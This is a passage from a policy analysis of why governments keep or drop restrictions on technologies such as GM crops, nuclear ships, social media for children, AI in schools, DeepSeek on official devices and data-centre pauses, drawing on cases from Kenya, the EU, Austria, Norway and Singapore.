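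Events after 2001 weaken the claim about outsiders. India and Brazil both admitted GM crops within four years, though foreign campaigners were still active. Yagci also reports on a statistical version of the theory, which uses a country's ties to the United States or the European Union to predict whether it joined the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in GM organisms. The predictions were correct for 22 of 39 countries, little better than chance. Foreign pressure probably matters most when a government is undecided and no strong domestic group has taken a side.

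Kenya stayed cautious the longest. In November 2012 its cabinet banned imports of GM food, shortly after a French study had linked GM maize to tumours in rats. The health minister had pressed for the ban, and the country's biosafety regulator said nobody had consulted it. The journal that published the study retracted it a year later, but the ban stayed. In 2015 William Ruto, then deputy president, promised to end the ban within two months, but the government did not lift it.

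The ban's gains and losses were uneven. Animal feed makers paid more for grain, and Kenyan public scientists could not release the insect-resistant maize they were testing. Maize farmers in the Rift Valley had some protection from cheap imports, although they had not started the ban. In 2019 the government allowed GM cotton, which is not grown for food.

Ruto became president in September 2022, during the worst drought in four decades, and his cabinet lifted the ban on 3 October. Opponents went to court, and in November 2022 the High Court suspended the decision while it considered the case. Another court rejected a challenge from the Law Society of Kenya in October 2023, and the High Court dismissed the remaining petitions in November 2024. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal again stopped the import and planting of GM crops until it could decide an appeal by a small farmers' group, the Kenyan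 Peasants League.

Ruto's election gave supporters of GM crops direct access to the cabinet, but people with little money or political influence could still petition the courts. That makes policy harder to predict from the interests of the powerful. Similar petitions stopped GM soya in Brazil for several years.

### A tentative rule

These cases suggest that a refusal tends to last when an organised group profits from it, and to end when the group that would profit from adopting the technology gains a say in the decision.

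The cases fit the second half of the claim better. Brazil lifted its ban once growers had a GM harvest that the government could not ignore, India approved GM cotton after Mahyco became its sponsor, and Kenya's cabinet changed its position when a supporter of GM crops became president. In Turkey, the farmers who wanted GM seed never had much influence, and the ban has held.

The first half of this explanation, that some group profits from the refusal, is weaker. It fits Zambia's vegetable exporters, who feared losing European customers, but Turkey's seed companies took up the cause late, and Kenya's maize farmers did not ask for the 2012 ban. New Zealand's nuclear ban has lasted almost forty years although no industry depends on it. A refusal can apparently survive without a group that profits from it, as long as nobody with access to government badly wants the technology.

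Access can also be added to the earlier sum, where G is the forgone gain as the decision-makers count it. A rough method is to multiply each group's gain by its access, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two million farmers would gain $100 million between them but have an access of only 0.02, their gain counts as $2 million. A company's gain of $10 million, at an access of 0.5, counts as $5 million. Nobody can measure access this precisely, but the example shows how a refusal can end without any change in the technology, because a different group gets access to the decision-makers.

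### The AI lobbies inside smaller states

Most smaller states have no frontier AI developer to lobby for, but they do have groups that buy AI, host it or fear it.

Ministries are often the first large customers for AI. In September 2025 Estonia began giving AI tools to about 20,000 secondary school pupils through a programme it runs with private companies. The ministry that would have to enforce a limit on AI in schools has therefore staked its reputation on the product. South Korea's science ministry has a similar double role, promoting the country's AI industry and enforcing its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. After companies complained that they were not ready, the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

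A state that has started buying a technology can still drop it. In March 2025 South Korea introduced AI textbooks for several school subjects, and publishers said they had invested about 800 billion won in them. Teachers' unions objected to the workload and the rushed introduction. After a change of government in June, the National Assembly removed the books' official textbook status in August, and roughly half of the schools using them had stopped by the autumn. The publishers had more money at stake than the teachers, but the election had ended their access to the government.

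Data centres create a different kind of supporter. When OpenAI announced a data centre in northern Norway in July 2025, one of its partners was Aker, a large Norwegian industrial group. As with Mahyco in India, the partnership gives a domestic company a stake in a foreign company's plans. That stake is fairly narrow, however. A company that rents out computers can serve foreign customers, so it may fight a limit on hosting AI much harder than a limit on using it in schools.

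Australia is the clearest test, because its government faced two decisions in the same few months. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea of letting AI developers train on copyrighted works without permission. It also advised pausing the government's plan for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI. Musicians, authors and news publishers campaigned against the copyright idea, and in October the attorney-general ruled it out. In December the government published a national AI plan without the mandatory guardrails. Three days later OpenAI and Australia's NextDC announced plans for a data centre in Sydney worth about A$7 billion.

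The government followed its expert body's advice against guardrails, which business also opposed, but rejected its copyright proposal, from which an organised industry stood to lose. The guardrails would have protected the public, but no industry would have profited from them. Interests and access can explain both decisions, which expert judgement alone cannot do. Ministers may also have found the case for paying authors more convincing than the case for new regulation.

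Australia's musicians and publishers want AI developers to pay for their work, not an end to AI, and a licensing deal would satisfy many of them. Developers can also train their models in other countries, so the rule protects the rights holders' bargaining position more than it limits the technology. A government that relies on such groups to defend a restriction may lose their support once they are paid.

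Fear of losing authority is a separate motive, closer to the Ottoman theory than to lobbying. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked about fifty posts by the chatbot Grok that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others, but left the chatbot running. In the printing model's terms, Turkey allowed the technology but blocked the uses that damaged the ruler's standing.

### What would count against the rule

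Elite interests can explain almost any outcome after the fact. A historian who looks hard enough will find a group that profited from a ban if it survived, or one that gained access to the technology if it fell. Similarly, one can always decide afterwards whether a ruling class felt secure.

The remedy is to identify the groups, what each stands to gain or lose, and their access to government before the outcome is known, using evidence such as company accounts, committee membership and records of ministers' meetings. A refusal would then count against the rule if it lasted for years although an organised group with access wanted the technology and no organised group profited from keeping it out. A refusal would also count against the rule if it ended with no change in who gains or who has access.

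Finland's return to landmines looks like the second kind. Its government reversed course because it judged a Russian attack more likely, and the record contains no evidence that an arms manufacturer had gained influence. The rule therefore probably does not hold where a military threat is strong. The theory about legitimacy in *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011) could also fail in some cases. It predicts that rulers will accept a blocked technology once they have other sources of legitimacy that the technology does not harm. A ruler who depended wholly on religious scholars and still welcomed mass printing would be evidence against it.

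The rule can be tested in Kenya, where the president, the public scientists and the feed makers all want GM maize. The main organised group with something to lose, the maize farmers, objects mostly to cheap imports. If the courts stop blocking GM maize, Kenyan farmers should be planting it within a few seasons, while imports remain in dispute for longer. If planting stalls anyway, with the same people in office, the rule is wrong about Kenya.

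## Regional blocs and rules that are hard to repeal

Kenyan judges have kept GM maize out of the fields against the wishes of an elected president. A regional bloc can obstruct its member governments in a similar way. In October 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), told Austria to wait a year before barring children under 14 from social media. Yet EU membership had helped Austria keep GM maize out of its fields for more than two decades, although the United States objected and the Commission wanted Austria to lift its ban.

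### How a bloc shelters a member

Most of the shelter comes from the size of the shared market. Suppose a foreign government threatens tariffs to get a refusal lifted. Carrying out the threat pays if

D > k × T

where D is the trade the government expects to recover, T is what its exporters sell to the other side, and k is the share of those sales they would lose to counter-duties. Take D = $300 million and k = 1%. The United States sells about $5 billion of goods a year to Austria, so in a quarrel with Austria alone its exporters would lose $50 million and the threat would pay. It sells about $370 billion to the EU, which sets trade policy for all its members, so in a quarrel with the whole bloc they would lose $3.7 billion.

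This protection depends on the bloc's willingness to retaliate. In 2025 the EU prepared counter-duties against American tariffs, then suspended them and accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States. A complainant can also target particular members. When the United States retaliated in 1999 against Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, it put 100% duties on about $117 million of European goods but spared Britain, which had opposed the ban.

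A bloc can also take on a member's legal defence. When another country challenges an Austrian trade restriction at the WTO, the EU is the defendant and its lawyers argue the case.

Smuggling is harder when the neighbours refuse the technology too. The EU has no customs checks between members, so there this protection depends entirely on what the neighbours choose. Czechia and Slovakia both border Austria and have grown GM maize, but only a hybrid kind and only on a few thousand hectares.

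In return, members give up the right to decide some things for themselves. Romanian farmers grew more than 100,000 hectares of GM soya in 2006. The EU had not authorised that crop for planting, so they had to stop when Romania joined in January 2007.

### National bans on GM maize

Once the EU authorises a GM crop, farmers may in principle plant it in every member state. Before 2015 a government could ban an authorised crop only provisionally, and only with new evidence of a risk, according to a statement by the EU's Council of ministers reproduced by the University of Reading. Austria used this rule to ban three kinds of GM maize between 1997 and 2000, and five other members imposed similar bans. Hungary banned the insect-resistant maize MON810 in January 2005, a few months after joining the EU.

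#### What the WTO condemned

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in May 2003 about the national bans and the EU's failure to approve any new GM crop since 1998. The panel's report came out on 29 September 2006, and WTO members adopted it on 21 November. *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester, 2007) describes it as the longest in the WTO's history. The table combines the WTO's summary (2006) with *From 800 pages to 1* (IELP Blog, 2006), a digest of the panel's interim report.

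| Issue | Panel's finding |
|---|---|
| Unofficial moratorium on approvals, June 1999 to August 2003 | Unlawful, because it caused undue delay |
| Applications for 27 named products | Undue delay in 24 of them |
| Bans by six member states | Unlawful, because none rested on a proper risk assessment |
| Whether GM products are safe | Not examined |
| Whether the EU may require approval before sale | Not examined |

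The panel thus ruled against the delays and the missing assessments but left the EU's approval system in place. The six governments' national bans failed for the same reason that Mexico's maize decree failed eighteen years later. The governments could not argue that the science was incomplete, because the EU's own scientific committees had found enough evidence to assess these crops. The panel asked for no remedy on the moratorium because it had already ended.

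#### Why the bans outlived the ruling

The Commission defended the national bans in Geneva while asking the members' ministers in Brussels to order their removal. Ministers refused in 2005, and in March 2009, 22 of the 27 governments voted against making Austria and Hungary lift their bans on growing GM maize. Some of those governments had bans of their own to protect, and others did not want Brussels deciding what farmers must be free to plant.

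In May 2008 the Commission ordered Austria to readmit two of the maize varieties for food and feed. Austria complied but kept its ban on planting them. The United States had asked the WTO that January for permission to retaliate, but put the request on hold within weeks. Canada and Argentina settled with the EU in 2009 and 2010. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still listed the American case as pending in 2025, nineteen years after the ruling.

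The bloc did not protect every Austrian ban. In 2003 the province of Upper Austria tried to ban all GM crops on its territory, and the Commission rejected the draft because the province had no new scientific evidence and no problem specific to it. The EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2007. The Commission could reject this ban on its own, but it could strike down the bans on individual crops only if the ministers did not block it. Whether a bloc protects a member's ban can therefore depend on which of its institutions makes the final decision.

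### The opt-out of 2015

In March 2015 the EU stopped trying to get its members to agree on genetically modified crops. According to the European Parliament (2015), a new directive let members restrict or ban planting for reasons that the EU's environmental risk assessment does not cover. A government could now cite land use, farm policy or the economic effects on its farmers, without having to show that a crop was dangerous.

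Before the EU authorises a crop, a member can ask the applicant company to exclude the member's territory, and it need not give a reason, according to Commission slides on a Hungarian government website. After authorisation, a member can pass its own ban but must give reasons. For crops that the EU had already authorised or was considering, members could request an exclusion until 3 October 2015.

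Nineteen members did so. Down To Earth lists Austria, Hungary, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Greece among them, along with Belgium for Wallonia only and the United Kingdom for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland only. The companies had a month to object. None did in Germany's case, according to *National prohibitions*, a page by the German food safety authority, BVL.

The opt-outs did not change what European farmers grew, according to an American government assessment that World Grain reported at the time. MON810 was the only GM crop grown in Europe, on little more than 100,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain. The other growers were Portugal, Czechia, Slovakia and Romania, and none of the five opted out. The directive let members do what they already wanted. MON810 protects maize against the corn borer, a caterpillar that is a serious pest in north-eastern Spain but a minor one in much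 of northern Europe, so members with little to gain from the crop could refuse it without a dispute while those with most to gain kept it.

An early study based on interviews with member states' representatives, which a researcher described in The Conversation, predicted that the opt-out would make states less likely to use the old emergency bans but would hardly change their votes on new crops. The prediction seems to have held, since MON810 is still the only significant GM crop grown in Europe.

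#### The feed that kept coming

Europe has largely refused to grow GM crops, but it imports them in large quantities. Between July 2024 and June 2025 the EU bought 14.5 million tonnes of soya beans and 20.1 million tonnes of soya meal, according to eFeedLink (2025), a news service for the feed trade. That is about 77 kg for each person in the EU. Most of it was GM, because nearly all soya grown in Brazil, Argentina and the United States is GM. The European Commission estimates that the EU imports 94% of its soya. It puts 2024–25 imports at 13.4 million tonnes, which is lower than eFeedLink's figures because it counts only the protein in the beans and meal.

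Growing the soya for these imports takes roughly 12 million hectares, at about 3.3 tonnes of beans per hectare. That is more than 100 times the area of GM maize in Europe in 2015. Critics have a point when they call it inconsistent to import GM crops while refusing to grow them, since any harm the crops do to soil or wildlife happens abroad. The refusal avoids only harms that occur on European fields, such as GM pollen reaching an organic farm.

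Refusing to grow GM crops while importing them has nevertheless been stable for a quarter of a century, because each group that could have upset it gets most of what it wants:

- Livestock farmers get cheap protein. A ban on GM feed would raise their costs at once, whereas a ban on planting costs most of them nothing.
- Exporters in the Americas sell their soya, so their governments have little reason to fight over European fields.
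- Shoppers mostly do not notice, because EU law requires no label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed.
- Seed companies lost a market, but they had stopped expecting much from it. Monsanto withdrew nearly all its applications for planting in Europe in 2013.

Mexico adopted the same split in 2025, and countries with quite different politics have it too. A 2015 Venezuelan law bans producing, using, selling and even researching GM organisms, yet the country imports GM soya and maize for food and feed, according to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*.

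### Switzerland and Peru, outside the bloc

Switzerland and Peru have each banned the planting of GM crops without belonging to a bloc that could defend them, which suggests that the EU was not essential to its members' bans.

| | Switzerland | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Popular vote, November 2005, 55.7% in favour | Act of Congress, December 2011 |
| First term | Five years | Ten years |
| Renewals | 2010, 2012, 2017, 2021 and 2025 | 2021 |
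| Current end date | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |

Switzerland is a poor test because it benefits from some of the EU's protection without being a member. It is surrounded by Germany, France, Italy and Austria, which all opted out of GM planting in 2015. Swiss feed importers have also agreed among themselves to buy GM-free soya, which the law does not require. They can do this because Swiss livestock farming is small and Swiss shoppers pay high prices.

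Peru is the better test, because its neighbours Brazil, Bolivia and Colombia all grow GM crops and it has a free-trade agreement with the United States, the largest grower. Its planting ban has still held except in the Piura valley, where the GM maize came from imported feed grain, not over a land border. Mountains and rainforest separate Peru's main farming areas from Brazil's soya fields, which may have helped the ban as much as a neighbour without GM crops would. Even so, Peru shows that a state can keep a planting ban without a bloc, provided it goes on importing.

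### A treaty that leaves out the hard question

A bloc can also bind its members while leaving the most disputed decision to each of them. Thirteen countries began negotiating a nuclear-free zone for the South Pacific in 1983 and signed the Treaty of Rarotonga in August 1985. Members may not make, acquire or test nuclear weapons, or let anyone station them on their territory, but each member decides for itself whether to let foreign ships and aircraft visit.

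Critics called the South Pacific nuclear-free zone "porous", according to CSIS's *Nuclear Alliances, the NPR, and the Curious Case of New Zealand*, and every negotiating state except Vanuatu had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The zone's treaty deliberately let each member decide whether to admit nuclear ships to its ports. Australia led the negotiations and wanted to keep its alliance with the United States, so a treaty that closed every port would have lost Australia and probably others. New Zealand shut its ports to nuclear ships and Australia kept its own open, and both stayed within the treaty.

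Like the EU's opt-out, the zone has lasted because it leaves the contested choice to each government. It did not help New Zealand when the United States cancelled exercises and suspended its security guarantee, because New Zealand's neighbours had promised nothing about ships. The treaty also has no common market behind it and no institution that could have responded on New Zealand's behalf. A bloc protects a member's refusal only when its members have agreed to refuse the same thing.

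### Austria's social media ban

In July 2026 Austria had a social media ban ready that it expected to keep. The draft sets a minimum age of 14 for platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat that have at least one feature on a list of addictive or unhealthy features, and it makes users prove their age. On 29 October the European Commission put the draft on hold for a year. Austria can now bring the ban into force at the end of July 2027 at the earliest without risking legal action by the Commission, according to News.at's *Social-Media-Verbot vorerst auf Eis gelegt* (2026).

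#### The legal ground

The Commission said it wanted to avoid splitting the single market. Press reports cite no article of law, but the dates match the waiting period in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), which requires governments to send the Commission their drafts of technical rules, including rules on online services, and wait three months before adopting them. If the Commission finds within those months that an EU proposal already before Parliament and the Council covers the same matter, the wait becomes 12 months from the day the Commission received the draft. *EU pauses national social media bans for a year, starting with Austria* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Austria sent its draft on 28 July, so the wait would end on 28 July 2027.

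The proposal was the EU Kids Act, which the Commission presented in September, after it had received Austria's draft. Some countries avoided Austria's wait because they had notified the Commission earlier. Greece did so early enough for the Commission's three months to run out first, so it will probably keep the ban it passed in October. According to Stanciuc, France also notified early and will probably be free to go ahead once it has revised its text. News.at's *Social-Media-Verbot* (2026) counts Italy among the countries that can go ahead, but Stanciuc reports that the Commission is still reviewing Italy's draft. Spain, Poland, Denmark and Slovenia are waiting with Austria.

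A government would gain little by passing its law during the waiting period. The EU's highest court held in 2000, in a dispute between two companies over olive oil labels, that national courts must not apply a technical rule adopted in that period. A platform fined under such a law could ask an Austrian court to ignore it. The directive has an exception for urgent cases, including the protection of minors, but only where serious and unforeseeable circumstances leave no time for consultation. Austria had been preparing its law for months, so it would struggle to meet that condition.

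#### Austria's answer

Austria complied under protest. Vice-Chancellor Andreas Babler and State Secretary Alexander Pröll wrote to the responsible commissioner that Austria had a finished draft, a working age check and a majority in parliament, but could not go ahead. They asked the Council to finish its work on the Kids Act by the end of January 2027 and the EU's institutions to reach a political agreement by March. If the talks drag on, they will ask the Commission again to allow national laws. Babler also promised to advance the Austrian law as far as possible so that it can take effect as soon as the wait ends.

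The government was divided. The liberal NEOS party, the smallest of the three in the coalition, welcomed the delay and called for a European solution. That made defiance less likely, since a quarrel with Brussels would also have split the cabinet.

Faster progress on the EU law could lengthen Austria's wait. If the Council adopts its formal first-reading position during the 12-month standstill, the standstill would extend to 18 months, and Austria would have to wait until late January 2028 unless the EU adopts or drops its law first.

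Austria may still get much of what it wanted. News.at's *Babler plädiert in Brüssel für Social-Media-Verbot* (2026) describes the Commission's proposal, which would bar children under 13, allow limited accounts under a parent's control from 13 to 15, and allow independent accounts only from 15. Compared with Austria's plan, this is looser for 13-year-olds and stricter for 14-year-olds. If it passes, the EU will replace one small country's restriction with a similar one for about 450 million people, which platforms would find much harder to ignore. If it stalls, Austria will have lost a year or more.

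Members of a looser bloc can act faster. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines blocked Grok within days of one another, and their regional association, ASEAN, had no power to make them wait. But they also could not have counted on its help if the United States had retaliated.

### The delay to the AI Act

The bloc can also lift a restriction for all its members. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or scoring borrowers. Providers must test and document these systems and arrange for human oversight. A company that meets the conditions may sell its system, so the Act restricts these uses rather than banning them.

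In June 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. A member state that wanted to keep the original dates could not, because the Act sets the same rules for the whole EU.

People explain the delay in at least three ways, and there is some evidence for each.

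**American pressure.** The timetable does not fit this explanation well. Washington complained about European digital rules throughout 2025, and that August the EU promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified" barriers to digital trade. But the duties most specific to American AI companies, those for general-purpose models, took effect the same month and stayed in force. If the EU had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would have started by loosening those duties.

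**Cost to European industry.** In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. High-risk duties fall on manufacturers, banks and hospitals all over Europe, so the companies that stood to gain from a pause were domestic and had easy access to ministers. The final package gave manufacturers more time. It also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and allowed the Commission to limit the overlap with existing rules on products such as toys and medical devices, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

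The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards for high-risk systems. Companies may comply without the standards, but at their own legal risk. The Commission first proposed tying the new dates to the arrival of the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the standards but kept those dates.

The missing standards made a delay easy to justify, and industry's costs explain why the package went beyond a delay. American pressure may have made ministers readier to agree, but the result can be explained without it. The law also contains new restrictions that a government simply retreating would not have added, including a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

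Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only postponed the problem. Supporters of the rules worry instead that a second delay will follow the first. What happens by the end of 2027 will help show which explanation for the delay is right. If the standards are ready by then and the dates move again, cost to industry was the main reason all along.

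### What entrenchment adds

Bloc rules are hard for a single member to change, and some states have tried to make their own refusals just as hard to change. Legal forms differ in how much support a refusal needs to survive and in whether it lapses if nobody acts.

| Form | Example | If nobody acts | Support needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Swiss and Peruvian moratoria | It ends | A majority at every end date |
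| Ordinary law | New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships | It continues | Enough to prevent a majority for repeal |
| Exclusion until further notice | EU opt-outs from GM planting | It continues | The government's own preference |
| Constitutional clause | Mexico's ban on planting GM maize | It continues | Just over a third of one chamber |

Suppose support in parliament for refusing a technology falls from 60% to 40%. A fixed-term ban lapses when its term ends, and a majority can repeal an ordinary law as soon as somebody proposes it. A constitutional ban that takes two-thirds to amend survives, because at most 60% would vote to remove it.

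Switzerland has renewed its GM crop ban five times, although a fixed term is on paper the weakest form of ban. The renewals have probably passed because a fixed term is easy to vote for. A legislator who would not ban GM crops permanently can still agree to another few years, and the government can present each renewal as time for research. But each renewal also gives opponents a chance to ask for concessions, as when the Swiss Parliament told the government to prepare rules for new breeding techniques. Peru's second term reduces that risk because it lasts fifteen years, long enough to run past three presidential elections.

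An exclusion that stays in force without further votes is harder to undo than it looks. Member states that opted out of growing GM crops can ask the EU to include their territory again, but most politicians would rather leave the matter alone than start a public argument the government could avoid.

#### Clauses that follow agreement

Countries often write a refusal into their constitution only after it is secure. In November 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected starting up the country's finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Parliament then banned nuclear power by law, but added the ban to the constitution only in 1999, thirteen years after the Chernobyl disaster, when hardly any Austrian politicians wanted reactors. Mexico likewise amended its constitution after GM maize had been out of its fields for years. The survival of such bans is weak evidence that the clauses protect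 them, because governments tend to entrench refusals that few people oppose.

Clauses that are hard to repeal matter most when the majority later changes its mind, which is also when governments look for a way around them. Palau's voters could not reach the three-quarters majority needed for a waiver, so they lowered the threshold. Lowering the threshold works where the constitution makes amending a rule easier than waiving it, and where a lasting majority wants the change enough to keep trying.

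Legal thresholds can also change to make refusal easier. Until 2015 an EU member needed new scientific evidence to ban an authorised GM crop, and Austria and Hungary kept bans that the Commission thought failed that test. The 2015 directive changed the test so that these bans passed. It gave nineteen governments a legal right to ban such crops, which several of them were already doing.

#### Changing the definition

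A government that lacks the votes to repeal a rule can sometimes change what the rule covers. Ecuador's 2008 constitution declares the country free of transgenic crops and seeds. In 2023 a ministerial agreement, which needed no referendum or legislative vote, excluded organisms without foreign or recombinant DNA from risk analysis, according to Plantae. This opened a path for many gene-edited plants.

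The EU is making a similar change by ordinary legislation. In December 2025 Parliament and the Council agreed that a gene-edited plant with no more than 20 genetic changes of specified kinds should count as equivalent to a conventional one. Member states will be able to ban the growing of more heavily edited plants, but not of plants that count as equivalent. Austria and Hungary, which won the right to refuse GM maize, would therefore have to let farmers plant many gene-edited crops.

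Mexico's clause, aimed at techniques that move genes across natural barriers to reproduction, may face the same test. Mexican officials now generally treat gene-edited plants as GM, but a later government could argue that editing a maize gene without adding foreign DNA moves no genes across such a barrier.

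## Which AI restrictions a smaller state can keep

The European Commission could delay Austria's social media ban because the ban restricted what private companies could offer the public. But a government rarely needs anyone's permission to decide what its own schools use. On 19 June 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that pupils in the first seven grades should, as a rule, have no access to generative AI, which produces text and pictures on request. Denmark, an EU member, issued similar guidance in November.

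The sum set out at the start comes out very differently for restricting chatbots in classrooms than for restricting them on every phone in the country. Its terms are leakage (L), the harm avoided (H), the gain forgone (G), the outside penalty (P) and the cost of enforcement (E). The outside reward (R) matters little here, because almost nobody pays a state to restrict AI.

### Generative AI in schools

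Norway's rule is a set of national recommendations, not a law. The government told its education directorate to issue them, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*. Pupils in grades 8 to 10 may use AI gradually and carefully once their teachers have learned enough about it, and older pupils should learn to use it well. Pupils who need AI-based tools for particular reasons may keep using them. The recommendations applied from the start of the school year in late August, and the youngest group is aged 6 to 13, according to The News International's *Norway considering ban on AI use in elementary schools* (2026).

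Press reports made the policy sound stricter than it is. Reuters called it a "near ban" and wrote that Norway had banned smartphones from schools in 2024 (*Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026)). Like the AI policy, the phone policy was a national recommendation, which schools carried out through their own rules. The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, took the same approach in August, when she asked municipalities and schools to write a ban on AI glasses into their rules of conduct (Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026)).

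The policy has broad support in parliament, which matters more to its survival than its legal form. Three Conservative members proposed age-adapted guidelines as part of a package against cheating, which also included a secure browser for written tests, according to the parliamentary committee report *Innst. 268 S (2025–2026)*. Parliament adopted the guidelines proposal unanimously in May. When the Labour government then announced its recommendations, a Conservative politician called the government "surprisingly passive". Since the Conservatives want a stronger policy, they are unlikely to repeal this one. Teachers are less united. The union for teachers with advanced degrees had long asked for national action, while the leader of the largest teachers' union welcomed clearer guidelines but thought that removing access for all primary pupils looked very intrusive.

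#### Compliance and homework

The available figures on AI use predate the rules, so they describe the use that the recommendations are meant to change and can't show whether schools follow them. In a national survey in autumn 2025, 65% of principals in primary schools said their pupils used AI. Citing the same survey, Marti, Rønning and Johansen (2026) report in *Kunstig intelligens i skolen*, a study for the education directorate, that 73% of primary and lower-secondary schools used AI tools, but only 25% of all such schools had a plan for using AI in teaching. They also interviewed 27 principals and found some use even at schools that had said they did not use AI. Several principals were unsure which tools their teachers and pupils had.

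A smaller state can restrict AI more easily on school accounts than in homework. In November 2026 Google switched off AI tools by default on pupils' school accounts, according to Digi.no's *Google skrur av kunstig intelligens for skoleelever som standard* (2026), so a school that does nothing now complies on those accounts. Denmark's education ministry found that 44% of the sixth- and eighth-graders it surveyed used AI for schoolwork, in class or at home, as B.T.'s *Minister* (2026) reported. Of those, 23%, or about one in ten of all pupils surveyed, used it to get answers without doing the task themselves. A rule about classrooms does not cover AI use at home.

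Schools can reduce this harm without catching the pupils who use AI. Nearly all the lower- and upper-secondary principals in the Norwegian study said AI had changed how they assess pupils, with fewer written assignments at home and more oral exams and supervised writing. If homework no longer counts towards a grade, a pupil gains less by having a chatbot do it.

#### What the pupils might miss

Neither H nor G is well measured for young children. A review of nearly 200 studies found that little is known about how AI affects younger pupils (Digi.no's *Unge dropper Google og spør KI om alt* (2026)). Norway's first research project on AI in schools concluded that the technology alone does not produce learning and that the teacher still matters, according to Forskning.no's *KI alene gjør ikke elevene bedre til å skrive* (2026). The government cites falling scores in the international PISA and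 PIRLS tests, and notes that one in four Norwegian pupils reads below the level needed for further education and work. But the test rounds published by June 2026 took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so AI did not cause the decline, though it could make it worse.

Because both terms are uncertain, the decision depends on which mistake ministers fear more. Nordtun said schools must not repeat the error of handing digital devices to the youngest pupils uncritically. A seven-year-old who waits until fourteen to use AI probably loses little that is hard to recover, whereas a child who never learns to write may lose a great deal, so waiting carries the smaller risk.

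An outside penalty for restricting AI in schools is unlikely, partly because similar rules exist in the technology's home country. *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026) describes New York City's one-year moratorium on generative AI for about 600,000 children from September 2026. The city went further than Norway by removing the software. Washington would find it awkward to treat a similar policy in Norway as a trade barrier. Stan also points out that the EU's AI Act covers AI used on pupils, such as grading software, but not AI that pupils use themselves, so it leaves this choice to national governments. Denmark, which sets grade 7 as the earliest start, stressed that it was issuing guidelines and not a general ban.

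### Particular models on official devices

Several smaller states have barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government work. Taiwan did so within two weeks of the January 2025 release of the model that made the company famous, and on 4 February Australia ordered it removed from all government systems and devices. Several South Korean ministries blocked it that month, and Czechia barred it from public administration in July. The United States did not bar it from civilian agencies' systems until October 2026 (The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026)).

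G is small in these cases because each ban covers only one supplier. An Australian official who cannot use DeepSeek can use an American model that is usually better, so the forgone gain is only the difference in price and quality between the two. Enforcement is also easy because the state owns the devices and employs the users.

Government bans on DeepSeek can miss other companies' products, because its models are open-weight and a software firm can build one into a tool without naming it. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes such third-party products as a major tracking problem for the American order, which does not cover private computers or personal use. A small state with fewer procurement staff will find these products harder to trace. But if the worry is that officials' data will travel to China, a copy running on a domestic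 server does less harm than the company's own app, so the hidden copies matter less than their number would suggest.

China is the likely source of any penalty. After the American order, its commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm to China's interests, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put duties of about 80% on Australian barley and later higher ones on Australian wine. No such duties followed Australia's DeepSeek ban, which lost China few sales and applied only to government offices, not to citizens or companies.

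A ban on all generative AI in government is harder to keep, because it leaves no substitute. In December 2023 the Netherlands told its civil servants that they could not, in principle, use chatbots for which the state had no contract. In April 2025 it replaced this with a position that permits generative AI under certain conditions. The change looks like the effect of a rising G, although the earlier position was always provisional.

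### Pauses on new data centres

Hosting limits have the longest record of any AI-related restriction, though governments introduced the first ones mainly to protect their electricity grids, land and water.

| State | The pause | Where the building went | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 | Johor in Malaysia, and Batam in Indonesia | Lifted in January 2022; in July 2023 four applicants received about 80 megawatts (MW) between them, on strict efficiency terms |
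| Ireland | From about 2021 the grid operator offered no new connections around Dublin, and expected this to last until 2028 | No reliable count; some developers turned to generating power from gas on site | In December 2025 the regulator set general conditions, including on-site or nearby generation or storage to match demand |
| Netherlands | Nine-month block from February 2022 on permits for the very largest centres | No reliable count; Meta dropped a planned site at Zeewolde that year | Became a lasting limit, with two northern areas exempt |

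Singapore is the clearest example of a refused activity moving nearby. Johor, across a narrow strait, had about 10 MW of data centres in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,300 MW, counting planned and half-built centres, or about sixteen times what Singapore had released. Johor also had cheap land and the whole industry was growing, but Singapore's pause contributed because customers in Singapore could use servers in Johor almost as well as servers at home.

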